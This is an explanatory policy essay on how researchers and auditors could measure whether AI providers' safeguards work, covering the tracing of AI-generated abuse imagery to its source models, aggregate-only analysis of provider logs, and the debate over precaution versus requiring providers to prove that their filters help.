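*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) suggests tracing circulating images of child sexual abuse back to the models that made them. Authorised organisations could then see whether fewer of the images came from a model after its provider strengthened the safeguards. They could also see whether more came from other models, which is the best available way to check whether misuse has moved there. Tracing would require platforms to cooperate, and the paper notes that companies may have little incentive to give researchers access.

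### Data that only providers hold

Outsiders can count the abusive pictures that people publish, but only the provider can see the requests it refused. Its records also contain:

- The total number of requests on each subject, without which nobody can calculate a misuse rate
- Filter scores and thresholds, and the dates on which the company changed them
- Links between accounts, such as a shared card or device
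- What people did after a block, including whether they reworded the request, left or opened another account
- The reason for each ban and the result of each appeal

Publishing providers' request logs would expose private photos and conversations and help attackers study the filters. For most questions, though, researchers don't need to see individual requests. They could write the analysis code, test it on artificial data and send it to the provider. The provider would run it on the real logs and return only totals, leaving out any group so small that someone might recognise a person in it.

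Researchers would then have to trust that the provider ran the right code. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access. The methods discussed included confidential computing, which runs a program in hardware that the machine's owner can't look into, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. These methods can show that a calculation was correct but not that the company supplied complete logs, so an auditor would still have to plant known requests and check that they appear in the results.

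A person has to look at some of the pictures, because totals are only as accurate as the labels used to count them. A small group of vetted reviewers could check a random sample on the provider's premises, without being able to copy anything. Only bodies with legal authority should review suspected child sexual abuse images.

### Who should have to prove what?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, argues for acting before people get hurt. It compares advanced AI with nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Under the proposal, the government would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, and independent examiners would check that companies have them. Similarly, under Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the provider may not release the assistant until it has shown that the risk is below the threshold.

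The case for precaution is strongest when the harm would be severe and permanent, as in an epidemic, because a company can quickly reverse a block on a customer. Proof that a control is needed may come only after a disaster. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 63%. The AI Security Institute argues that even imperfect safeguards may provide useful time. If they delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, governments and companies can use the delay to prepare.

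The opposing view is that anyone who restricts lawful activity should first show that the restriction helps. Each wrongful block affects a real person, while the harm it is meant to prevent may be hypothetical. Almost any feature could contribute to some disaster, so fear of the worst case could justify banning nearly everything. Restrictions also tend to stay, because providers get blamed for a scandal but rarely for thousands of small refusals. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection, warning that overcautious estimates risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

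The two sides disagree partly about values, and more data won't resolve that part of the disagreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) accepts that public discussion is needed to decide which trade-offs between risks and benefits are acceptable. It also describes the choice of baseline as unresolved.

But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because evidence accumulates faster for some harms than for others. Fake nudes and deceptive photographs are common enough for a large provider to measure a new filter's effect within weeks. If people are suffering serious harm, the provider can introduce the filter immediately. It should also set a date on which the filter ends unless the results support keeping it, so that legitimate users don't face a useless restriction indefinitely.

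No trial could measure how a control on help with mass-casualty weapons affects actual attacks. It is therefore reasonable to require a safety case before release, provided that the developer or regulator can point to a plausible route to harm and to tests in which the model gives more help than existing tools. Without that condition, precaution could justify restricting any model.

A provider that argues for or against a filter should have to publish the relevant data, since nobody else can produce it. That means the filter's false positive rate if the provider says the filter is necessary, or the misuse rate without it if the provider says it would be useless.
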